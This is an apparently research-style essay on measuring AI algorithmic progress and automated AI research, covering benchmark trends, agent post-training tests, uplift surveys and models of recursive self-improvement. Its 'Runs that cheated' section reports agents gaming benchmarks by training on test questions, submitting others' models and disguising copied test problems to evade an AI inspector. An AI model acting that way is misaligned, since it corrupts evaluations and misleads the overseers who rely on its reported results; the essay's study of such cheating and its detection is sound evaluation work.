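Methods that lower costs also leave the top score unchanged unless someone spends the savings on a better model. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides the reduction into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the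 chips. Matching GPT-2 for less money did not raise the top scores, because the best models were already far ahead of it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows that the same progress in methods can raise scores or reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. It estimates that methods shared across the industry added 0.7 units to models' scores on a logistic curve. At the frontier, this gain was part of a 2.5-unit rise between LLaMA 2 and GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Among small models, it helped keep the score at about 15% while training compute fell 50-fold. A graph of top scores shows only the contribution at the frontier.

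Some improvements don't appear in measures of compute efficiency. FlashAttention, a way of organising calculations on a chip, made some early training setups three times as fast without reducing the number of operations. Engineers also have to keep solving new problems to use larger clusters as fully as they used smaller ones. If they succeed, an outsider records that the company used more compute, but not the methods that made this possible.

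### Reasoning training

Benchmark scores did reflect one major new method immediately. After o1-preview came out in September 2024, reasoning models quickly pulled ahead on three of Epoch AI's four measures. Researchers had already been using reinforcement learning and asking models to work through problems in steps, which raises the question of whether earlier scores showed any sign of the coming improvement.

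Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose a company lets a model try a hard problem 1,000 times. If each attempt has a one-in-ten-million chance of success, the company will almost certainly find nothing to reward. If the chance is one in a thousand, it will find one success on average, and training can begin. A model with either success rate would most likely score zero on a benchmark of 300 such problems with one attempt each. Counting successes over thousands of attempts would reveal the difference, but normal leaderboards don't include these counts.

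This also explains why reasoning training might have failed if it had been tried earlier. Epoch AI thinks it would plausibly have been wasted on models the size of GPT-2. According to Forethought, several studies found that small models stop improving under reinforcement learning at a much lower level of performance than larger ones. That suggests the benefit of reasoning training depends on scale, but nobody has measured how it changes with compute. An experiment to measure this would be hard to design, because reasoning training follows several other stages that also differ between models. The benefit may also be greatest on unfamiliar tasks, where researchers have no agreed way to measure improvement.

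OpenAI's own experiments could have given it earlier evidence than public scores gave outsiders. But small experiments can also overstate a method's value. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company therefore can't judge a method just by counting its promising small results.

The gains from reasoning training showed up quickly in benchmark scores, partly because the training and most benchmarks rely on the same kind of checkable answers. If a method had improved judgement by a similar amount, far fewer benchmarks would have measured the improvement.

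### Training aimed at benchmarks

The opposite error is to count a narrow gain as a general advance. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that its developers designed to raise benchmark scores, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge expects Llama 2 to know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but agrees that nobody needs a model for that. Mathematics and code are useful, so training for the tests also made Qwen3 better at real work, but this does not mean that it improved equally at everything else.

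In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, models trained on the narrower of two datasets scored higher. The Pile, a public dataset, draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The post attributes this to the ten benchmarks, which consist largely of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and patents and code may help little with those. A developer who wanted a higher score would drop the Pile, and the model would lose knowledge that these benchmarks don't test. The comparison has weaknesses, since the efficiency figure for the Pile relies on extrapolation and the Pile's larger size should help it in bigger runs.

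Epoch AI guesses that training aimed at benchmarks should lower estimates of progress only slightly, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks. But for a slope ratio, which compares yearly gains before and after a breakpoint, the change in such training matters more than its amount. If general gains go from 8 to 16 points a year and the training adds 2 points a year throughout, measured gains go from 10 to 18, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.8. If general gains stay at 8 points a year but the training adds nothing before the breakpoint and 4 points a year after it, scores show a 1.5-fold acceleration.

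### Delay or blindness

A defender of benchmarks can accept most of these cases and reply that important methods eventually raise scores on broad benchmarks. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction did, and reasoning training did so within months. Developers also keep adding tests for abilities that earlier benchmarks missed. Delays may be short at the frontier because, as Forethought argues, the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes too large to overlook as training runs grow. It estimates that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM a hundredfold today.

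This defence works well for methods that raise performance on tasks people already test. It works less well for methods that make models cheaper, since the savings may go into lower prices instead of higher scores, and for research judgement, where good tests are scarce. It becomes circular if a method counts as important only once it has raised a benchmark score. To find out whether benchmarks missed an important method, one needs some other sign of its importance, such as what it lets people do.

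The delay between a discovery and its effect on scores can distort the measured pace if the delay varies. A constant two-year delay would only shift the graph of scores by two years, but the delay often depends on how fast companies buy compute. Suppose researchers find one useful method a year, and each raises scores only in training runs ten times as large as the previous one needed. If runs grow tenfold every two years, a new method raises scores every two years, and unused methods accumulate. If companies then start growing their runs tenfold every year, new methods raise scores twice as often, although researchers still find only one a year.

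The reverse could happen if AI systems began to find such methods much faster while training runs stopped growing. Discoveries would accumulate, but the benchmark trend would stay flat until a company had enough compute to use them.

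## Tests in which AI systems raise the scores themselves

When an AI agent tries to raise a benchmark score by itself, researchers can tell who or what found a better method, which they can't tell from a benchmark trend. The agent gets a model and a fixed amount of computing time, and any gain over the starting point is its own. Researchers judge the size of the gain by comparing it with what people achieved on the same problem.

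Many of these tests report the agent's result as a share of the improvement that human engineers achieved. If a model scores 20% at the start and engineers have trained a version that scores 60%, an agent that brings the model to 50% has gained 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. The percentage depends on how hard the engineers tried, so an agent can exceed 100% by beating a careless human attempt.

### Competitions and speedruns

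MLE-bench and RE-Bench are two early tests, both from 2024. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset, and it ranks agents against the human leaderboards. In RE-Bench, agents and human experts work on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best score on MLE-bench rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. On AI research tasks, agents of 2024 and 2025 beat human experts when time was short but lost when it was long, probably because an agent can try many variations while a person is still reading the code, but runs out of useful ideas sooner.

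*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a contest in which volunteers train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an agent starts from one record-holder's program and tries to match the next record. If the next record cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered half of the speed-up.

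Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. The best agent recovered 46% when Zhao and colleagues described the next improvement to it in three ways, including pseudocode. When they had this agent build on its own earlier programs instead of the human ones, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. So an agent that can improve a good starting point once can't necessarily keep improving its own results, which it would have to do for its gains to compound.

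Those agents used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect reported that agents had beaten its human baseline on a version of the speedrun through a large-scale search of training configurations. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes another test, which counts training steps instead of minutes, so it rewards methods that learn faster but not code that runs faster. These results aren't on the same scale as those of Zhao and colleagues. The training data of later models may also include the winning programs, because the contestants publish them.

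### Turning a raw model into an assistant

Post-training is closer to what AI companies do than a speedrun is. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four small base models, which had been through pretraining only. In each run, an agent had 10 hours on a single H100 chip to raise one model's score on one of seven benchmarks. It had internet access but received no training data or starter code.

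The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. It therefore closed 36% of the gap between the two. Agents improved quickly, as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%.

Much of this gain may have little to do with research. Base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without further training, about 5 points below the best agent. Rank and colleagues expect an agent to get from 7.5% to about 30% fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following. They see closing the remaining gap to the official models as the real challenge.

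Newer agents now score in that range. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results separately for each base model. GPT-5.5 brought one base model to 27.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol brought the same model to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The two agents closed 57% and 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. Scores can also rise without a better agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent a more structured workflow designed by people. It also describes a way to generate many similar practice tasks, which developers could use to train models to do post-training. If developers do this, part of any later rise in scores will come from practice at this kind of test.

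An agent that works toward one known benchmark has an easier job than a company that needs a model to be good at many tasks. One agent brought a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions. Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had trained it for general use.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) removed this advantage by not telling agents which benchmarks it would use. Ten agents each had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time and $300 for model calls. All started from the same NVIDIA base model, which has about 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. Huang and colleagues tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks and also had people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

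The model that GPT-6 Astra trained did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap to NVIDIA's own post-trained version on the 12 capability benchmarks where that gap was large enough to measure. NVIDIA's version answered without step-by-step reasoning, so it probably wasn't at its strongest. People rated NVIDIA's version slightly higher than Astra's model, 1,182 to 1,161, but the two were level once Huang and colleagues adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers.

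Benchmark scores and people's votes only partly agreed. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on a mathematics competition, three times the score of NVIDIA's version, but ranked eighth of ten in the human ratings. It had learned to reason at length, and often gave people a short or forced answer.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent three more days and the votes on its own model. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the adjusted human ratings, while the median benchmark result rose by only 2 points of the gap. The models that gained on benchmarks generally weren't the ones that gained in the human ratings. Ten models provide limited evidence, but most of what the agents improved in the second round didn't show up in the benchmarks.

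### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs each time it releases a model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats.

| Model | Date | Average speed-up | Ratio to the model before |
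|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3× | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 1.5 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up, so by this measure Claude passed human experts in under a year. Here too, whether its progress accelerated depends on the scale used. The last three steps added about 14, 17 and 18 to the speed-up over ever shorter intervals, which looks like acceleration. In percentage terms, the speed-up grew by roughly a third per month up to Opus 4.6 and by about a quarter per month after that, which looks steady or slightly slower.

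The 52-fold figure compares the running time of one program before and after Claude's changes. The final program takes about 2% of the original time, so at least 98% of the original time was avoidable. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains large models, so that code is unlikely to contain as much. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on the starting code and isn't a real-world training speed-up.

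Speed-ups also don't grow in proportion to work, so dividing 52 by 4 doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as productive as a person. In a similar Anthropic test, models speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up on that test with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with forty. Going from 200 to 300 thus takes a person thirty-two more hours, compared with seven for going from 4 to 200. For the training-code task, Anthropic gives only one human reference point, which isn't enough to convert 52 into hours.

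Even a true 52-fold speed-up of training code would speed up research much less, because training is only one part of the work. If researchers spend 30% of a project waiting for training runs and 70% on other work, making the runs 52 times as fast cuts the project to about 71% of its original time (70% plus 30% divided by 52). The whole project is then about 1.4 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts that stay slow limit the overall speed.

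The harness affected results on the kernel test too. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speed-up with the standard harness and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. The newer Mythos Preview reached less than that, 399-fold, with the standard harness.

### Runs that cheated

Some agents raised their scores without improving anything, for example by training on the test questions or by handing in a model that someone else had trained. In PostTrainBench, a second AI model inspected each run's code and data. It flagged 23 runs by five agents in the later round of testing, and Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the score of the untouched base model. Opus 4.6 had the best average and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Anthropic found two kinds of cheating by Mythos Preview that it hadn't seen on its own tasks before. Anthropic left invalid runs out of the final scores, and people checked every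 run that had set a top score.

These rules can give different results for the same behaviour. If an agent honestly reaches 30% in four runs and cheats in a fifth, its average is 30% when the testers drop the fifth run and 25.5% when they replace the fifth score with a base score of 7.5%. Undetected cheating is worse for a measure of pace, because scores rise faster than ability if newer agents hide their cheating better. Rank and colleagues describe one case in which Opus 4.6 disguised copied test problems by renaming them. They also acknowledge that their AI inspector may miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

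### Known recipes and new methods

Most of the gains in these tests come from familiar techniques. Every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, always as a second step and using a published method. The agents focused on choosing data and adjusting settings, and wrote up to ten versions of the same training program. Seven months later, all ten agents in RSI Arena also started with supervised fine-tuning on public data. Six then used a standard method for training on people's preferences between answers.

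In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for novelty in AI systems' solutions. They gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks, which lasted 2 to 12 hours each. AI judges reviewed each model's best attempt at each task. Only 3 of these 252 solutions counted as new approaches. The rest mainly adapted or combined established techniques, and Li and colleagues call the agents "engineering optimizers" rather than autonomous researchers. The models tested date from before mid-July 2026, so the finding doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra.

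The tasks themselves discourage invention. Li and colleagues begin each one with a working but deliberately poor program, and the quickest way to improve it is to apply what experts already know. Some designs leave even less room for invention, such as *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which agents select training data over five rounds and can change a few settings within a fixed range, while the rest of the training process stays frozen. A human expert with ten hours and one chip would probably use a standard method too, and it would be useful to know how often expert solutions to the same tasks count as new.

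An agent limited to one chip for ten hours could find a scale-dependent improvement like the Chinchilla correction, see almost no benefit in its score, and sensibly go back to adjusting the learning rate. A shortage of new methods in small tests is therefore weak evidence about what agents could find with a company's computing power, although it is also no evidence that they would find anything.

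In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic replies that novelty matters less than it seems. Ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. If that is right, agents that only apply known techniques could still speed up much of the work.

### Research questions without a published answer

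External testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning task whose creators had found five key insights and kept them private, so the model could not look them up. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same four, but they based this estimate on people's work on a simpler version of the task.

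The result is better evidence of research ability than a faster program is, because the task's authors considered the insights genuine and the model had to test hypotheses to reach them. But the task was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback, which the testers thought might make it especially easy to automate. It also had five insights to find, whereas a researcher with a new question may be looking for an improvement that doesn't exist. Mythos Preview judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It also had very little time, so the testers regard its result as a lower bound.

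In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also removed the clear feedback. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPU time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote as if for the conference.

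The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and some of its early ideas resembled the authors' own. It then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and settled for weak negative results. In one case it had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. When AI reviewers it consulted pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, it added caveats instead of changing its approach. Both runs left more than half of the budget for model calls unspent.

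Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nearly all expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but it didn't. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew an AI had written the papers and they had favourite approaches of their own. But the faults they named seem too basic for bias to explain, and repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced nearly all the same failures. These weaknesses might not last long, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models.

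A third experiment had a much better result. It concerned AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026, Anthropic had agents built on Claude study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is again the share of a gap that is closed, here the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and that the agents closed 97%.

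The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, and shared their findings as they worked in parallel. But the comparison with people is unequal, because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents didn't have to make the decisions that had gone wrong in the two case studies, such as what would count as a good enough answer.

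All three experiments ran for days, so the contrast between 97% and two rejections suggests that a clear score matters at least as much as the length of the task. An agent can use repeated trial and error in place of judgement when it has a score to raise, but without one it has to decide whether a failure means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small.

### From an agent's score to the pace of research

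These tests rule out two explanations for rising scores that the benchmark trend leaves open. They fix the compute available for training, so a bigger training budget can't explain the gain, and they leave people out of the work, so the gain comes from the agent and its harness. But the agent's own reasoning also uses compute, which testers seldom fix as tightly, so an agent may outscore the last one only because more was spent on running it. Li and colleagues estimate an average cost per task of about $90 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.50 for GPT-5.5, whose best attempts scored nearly as well.

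Time budgets are harder to interpret. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and agents given 20 hours often quit before the tenth. Huang and colleagues found no link between the GPU time an agent used and the quality of its model. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to two others that had each taken about 1,000 GPU-hours. Progress in the first ten hours therefore can't be extrapolated to a year. A research team keeps improving its models for years, partly by noticing when its current approach has stopped producing gains.

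Failing these tests is also more informative than passing them. Anthropic originally used its suite of research tasks to rule out dangerous capability, reasoning that a model that can't do these tasks can't speed up research very much. Once its models passed, the suite could no longer rule out dangerous capability, but passing didn't show that the models had it. In April, the company still judged that Mythos Preview was far from able to replace its researchers, based mainly on watching the model at work.

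Converting agents' scores into a rate of research would require knowing what share of AI research consists of raising a well-defined number with quick feedback. Suppose agents made all such work instant, and everything else took as long as before. Research would go twice as fast if that work had taken up half of researchers' time, and ten times as fast if it had taken up nine tenths. Anthropic's account of how progress happens implies a large share. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is work of this kind, and it can't be determined from agents' benchmark scores.

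## Evidence from inside the research process

In 2026, several AI companies began to publish parts of the records they keep of how their researchers work. These records are evidence about whether the people who build AI systems now get more done, which benchmark trends and tests of agents working alone can't establish. Estimating the effect on the pace of AI progress would still take a further calculation, because a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't make AI progress twice as fast.

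### From faster researchers to faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a researcher or team. A team that finishes three projects in the time it would otherwise need for one has an uplift of 3. The progress multiplier applies to AI progress as a whole, so it also depends on whatever the team has to wait for. A simple model links the two:

progress multiplier = uplift^α

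The exponent α (alpha) measures how much progress depends on research labour. If α is 1, progress speeds up as much as the researchers do, and if α is 0, it doesn't speed up at all. The formula comes from a common assumption in economics, that output is proportional to labour^α × compute^(1 − α). An uplift of 3 acts like tripling the labour, so if compute stays the same, output rises by a factor of 3^α.

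Nobody has measured α well, but one can calculate it from an assumed uplift and the speed-up in progress it would produce. If doubling the pace of AI progress would take a 40-fold uplift, α is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a 4-fold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Benjamin Todd assumes a stronger link in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He cites a spring 2026 estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made researchers at Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive. Todd thinks this would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which implies an α of ln 1.2 / ln 1.6, or about 0.39.

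| Uplift | Progress multiplier if α = 0.19 | Progress multiplier if α = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4× | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6× | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 40× | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The uplift needed to double the pace could be 6-fold or 40-fold, depending on α, an exponent that people mostly guess. Todd reports that Anthropic estimated a 4-fold uplift would less than double the pace, which holds for any α below 0.5.

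The main reason to expect a low α is that an idea for a better model is worth little until it is tested, and testing takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and the rest into final training runs. If agents let a team prepare ten times as many experiments but the team has the same number of chips, most of the experiments will wait in a queue.

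Faster researchers can partly avoid this bottleneck. They can catch a bug before it ruins a run, try an idea on a smaller model first, or choose their experiments more carefully. How far such work can replace chips is a central point of dispute, and Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this was inconclusive. If α stays at 0.39, a 100-fold uplift would make progress 6 times as fast. But by Amdahl's law, no uplift can more than double the pace if half of every project is spent waiting for experiments. The formula is therefore more reliable for small uplifts than for large ones.

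### Whether the gains could sustain themselves

Better models may raise uplift further, which would lead to still better models. Tom Cunningham of METR, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues ask when this loop would become what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. A progress multiplier of 2 does not imply such an acceleration, since a company could double its pace once and then stay there.

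Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of compute efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from comparing models with different amounts of training compute. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.
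3. The response of research effort to capability is the proportional gain in effort from each additional ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence about it.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Each ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

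Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how large the gain has been. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold uplift. Over 16 points, that is about 9% each, which is too little. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate uplift and their labour is only one part of research effort.

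The result is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

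Such an acceleration could also stall once most of the cost of model training comes from parts that AI can't improve. Some parts can also improve only so much. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

A benchmark trend is a poor guide to whether the loop of AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because a company is buying more chips.

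### How staff judge their own uplift

The 4-fold uplift in this calculation comes from a survey, and people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They thus overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

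AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown result is out of date, but people may still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that severe selection effects were forcing it to redesign the study. For example, a developer who expects AI to save her a day on a task has good reason not to submit that task to a study that might randomly forbid her from using AI. If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured speedup is too low. METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, according to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with* (2026).

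METR has since piloted a design in which nobody has to work without AI. According to its research notes, participants each have eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and are randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. This design measures the uplift of one model over another, which is close to what Cunningham and colleagues need for their threshold. However, one well-defined task with a clear score isn't representative of a research job.

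Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey was too weak to support the claim.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become such a replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely" (under 50%). Sixteen people who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 45%.

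Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. In the end, 15 chose the lowest answer, and one never answered the question directly. The survey's introduction also described it to staff as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table included a question about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have made the model look less capable.

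METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that anyone had used it to substantially automate a risky field of research. It also pointed out that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because AI could speed up research enormously by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

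Reported uplift also depends on who answers and when. In METR's early 2026 survey, technical workers reported uplifts between 1.4 and 2. At Anthropic, the median reported uplift was 2 for Opus 4.6 in February, and the average was 4 for Mythos Preview in the spring. Todd suspects that the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to respond. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which suggests that sceptics of self-reports can also underestimate the speedup.

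Output can be measured without asking researchers to judge their own speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have given individual researchers an uplift above 2. If a researcher's output follows a power formula like the one for progress, and coding has an exponent of one third, eight times as much code doubles that output. But this holds only if the new code is as valuable as the old. Agents may write more lines for the same job, or write programs that nobody would have bothered with before.

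### OpenAI's records of real tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed records. For its September 2026 report, it used an AI system to review tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. The system estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. A November update extended the series with a revised method. OpenAI reported that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

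Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
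| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Success rates differ less between broader categories of tasks. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. If researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, in equal amounts, the overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the delegated tasks, the rate rises to 63%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its increase. Such changes can also lower the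 overall rate, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

Agents also needed help with many of the tasks they completed. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

Researchers have nonetheless come to depend on the agents. By October, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's list prices. Some teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so the record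 can't be attributed to agents alone.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. In the model of labour and compute above, these two answers are enough to calculate both uplift and α:

1. If a team with agents and 60% of its people matches a full team without agents, each person's uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.
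2. If a team with agents and 70% of its compute also matches the full team without agents, then 1.7^α × 0.7^(1 − α) = 1, which gives an α of about 0.41.
3. The progress multiplier is then 1.7^0.41, or about 1.2.

These values are very close to Todd's, but they come from hypothetical questions to staff, so they have all the weaknesses of surveys. They could also be too low if respondents imagined using older agents instead of working without AI.

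Infobae reports that, in response to another survey question, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is close to the company's 2025 criterion for its "High" level of self-improvement.

Researchers still attributed most of the central ideas behind recent models to people. Pretraining staff credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Post-training and safety monitoring staff credited people with every idea they named for both models.

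The capabilities of OpenAI's models have risen much less steeply than its use of agents. OpenAI's frontier has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, according to iXBT, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public trend since late 2024. These two rates can't be used to calculate a slope ratio without a comparable figure for OpenAI's earlier models. Still, agent work increased 11-fold between May and October, and the pace of improvement has not visibly increased by anything close to that. Compute bottlenecks would explain the difference, as would a delay of several months between faster research and the models that benefit from it.

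Anthropic's September figure, from its R&D Automation Index, is that Claude "leads" 26% of model R&D under human supervision. If this share represents hours of human work, and those tasks now take people no time, staff would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. Supervision lowers that figure and help with the other 74% raises it, so the uplift could be well above or below 1.35.

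### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

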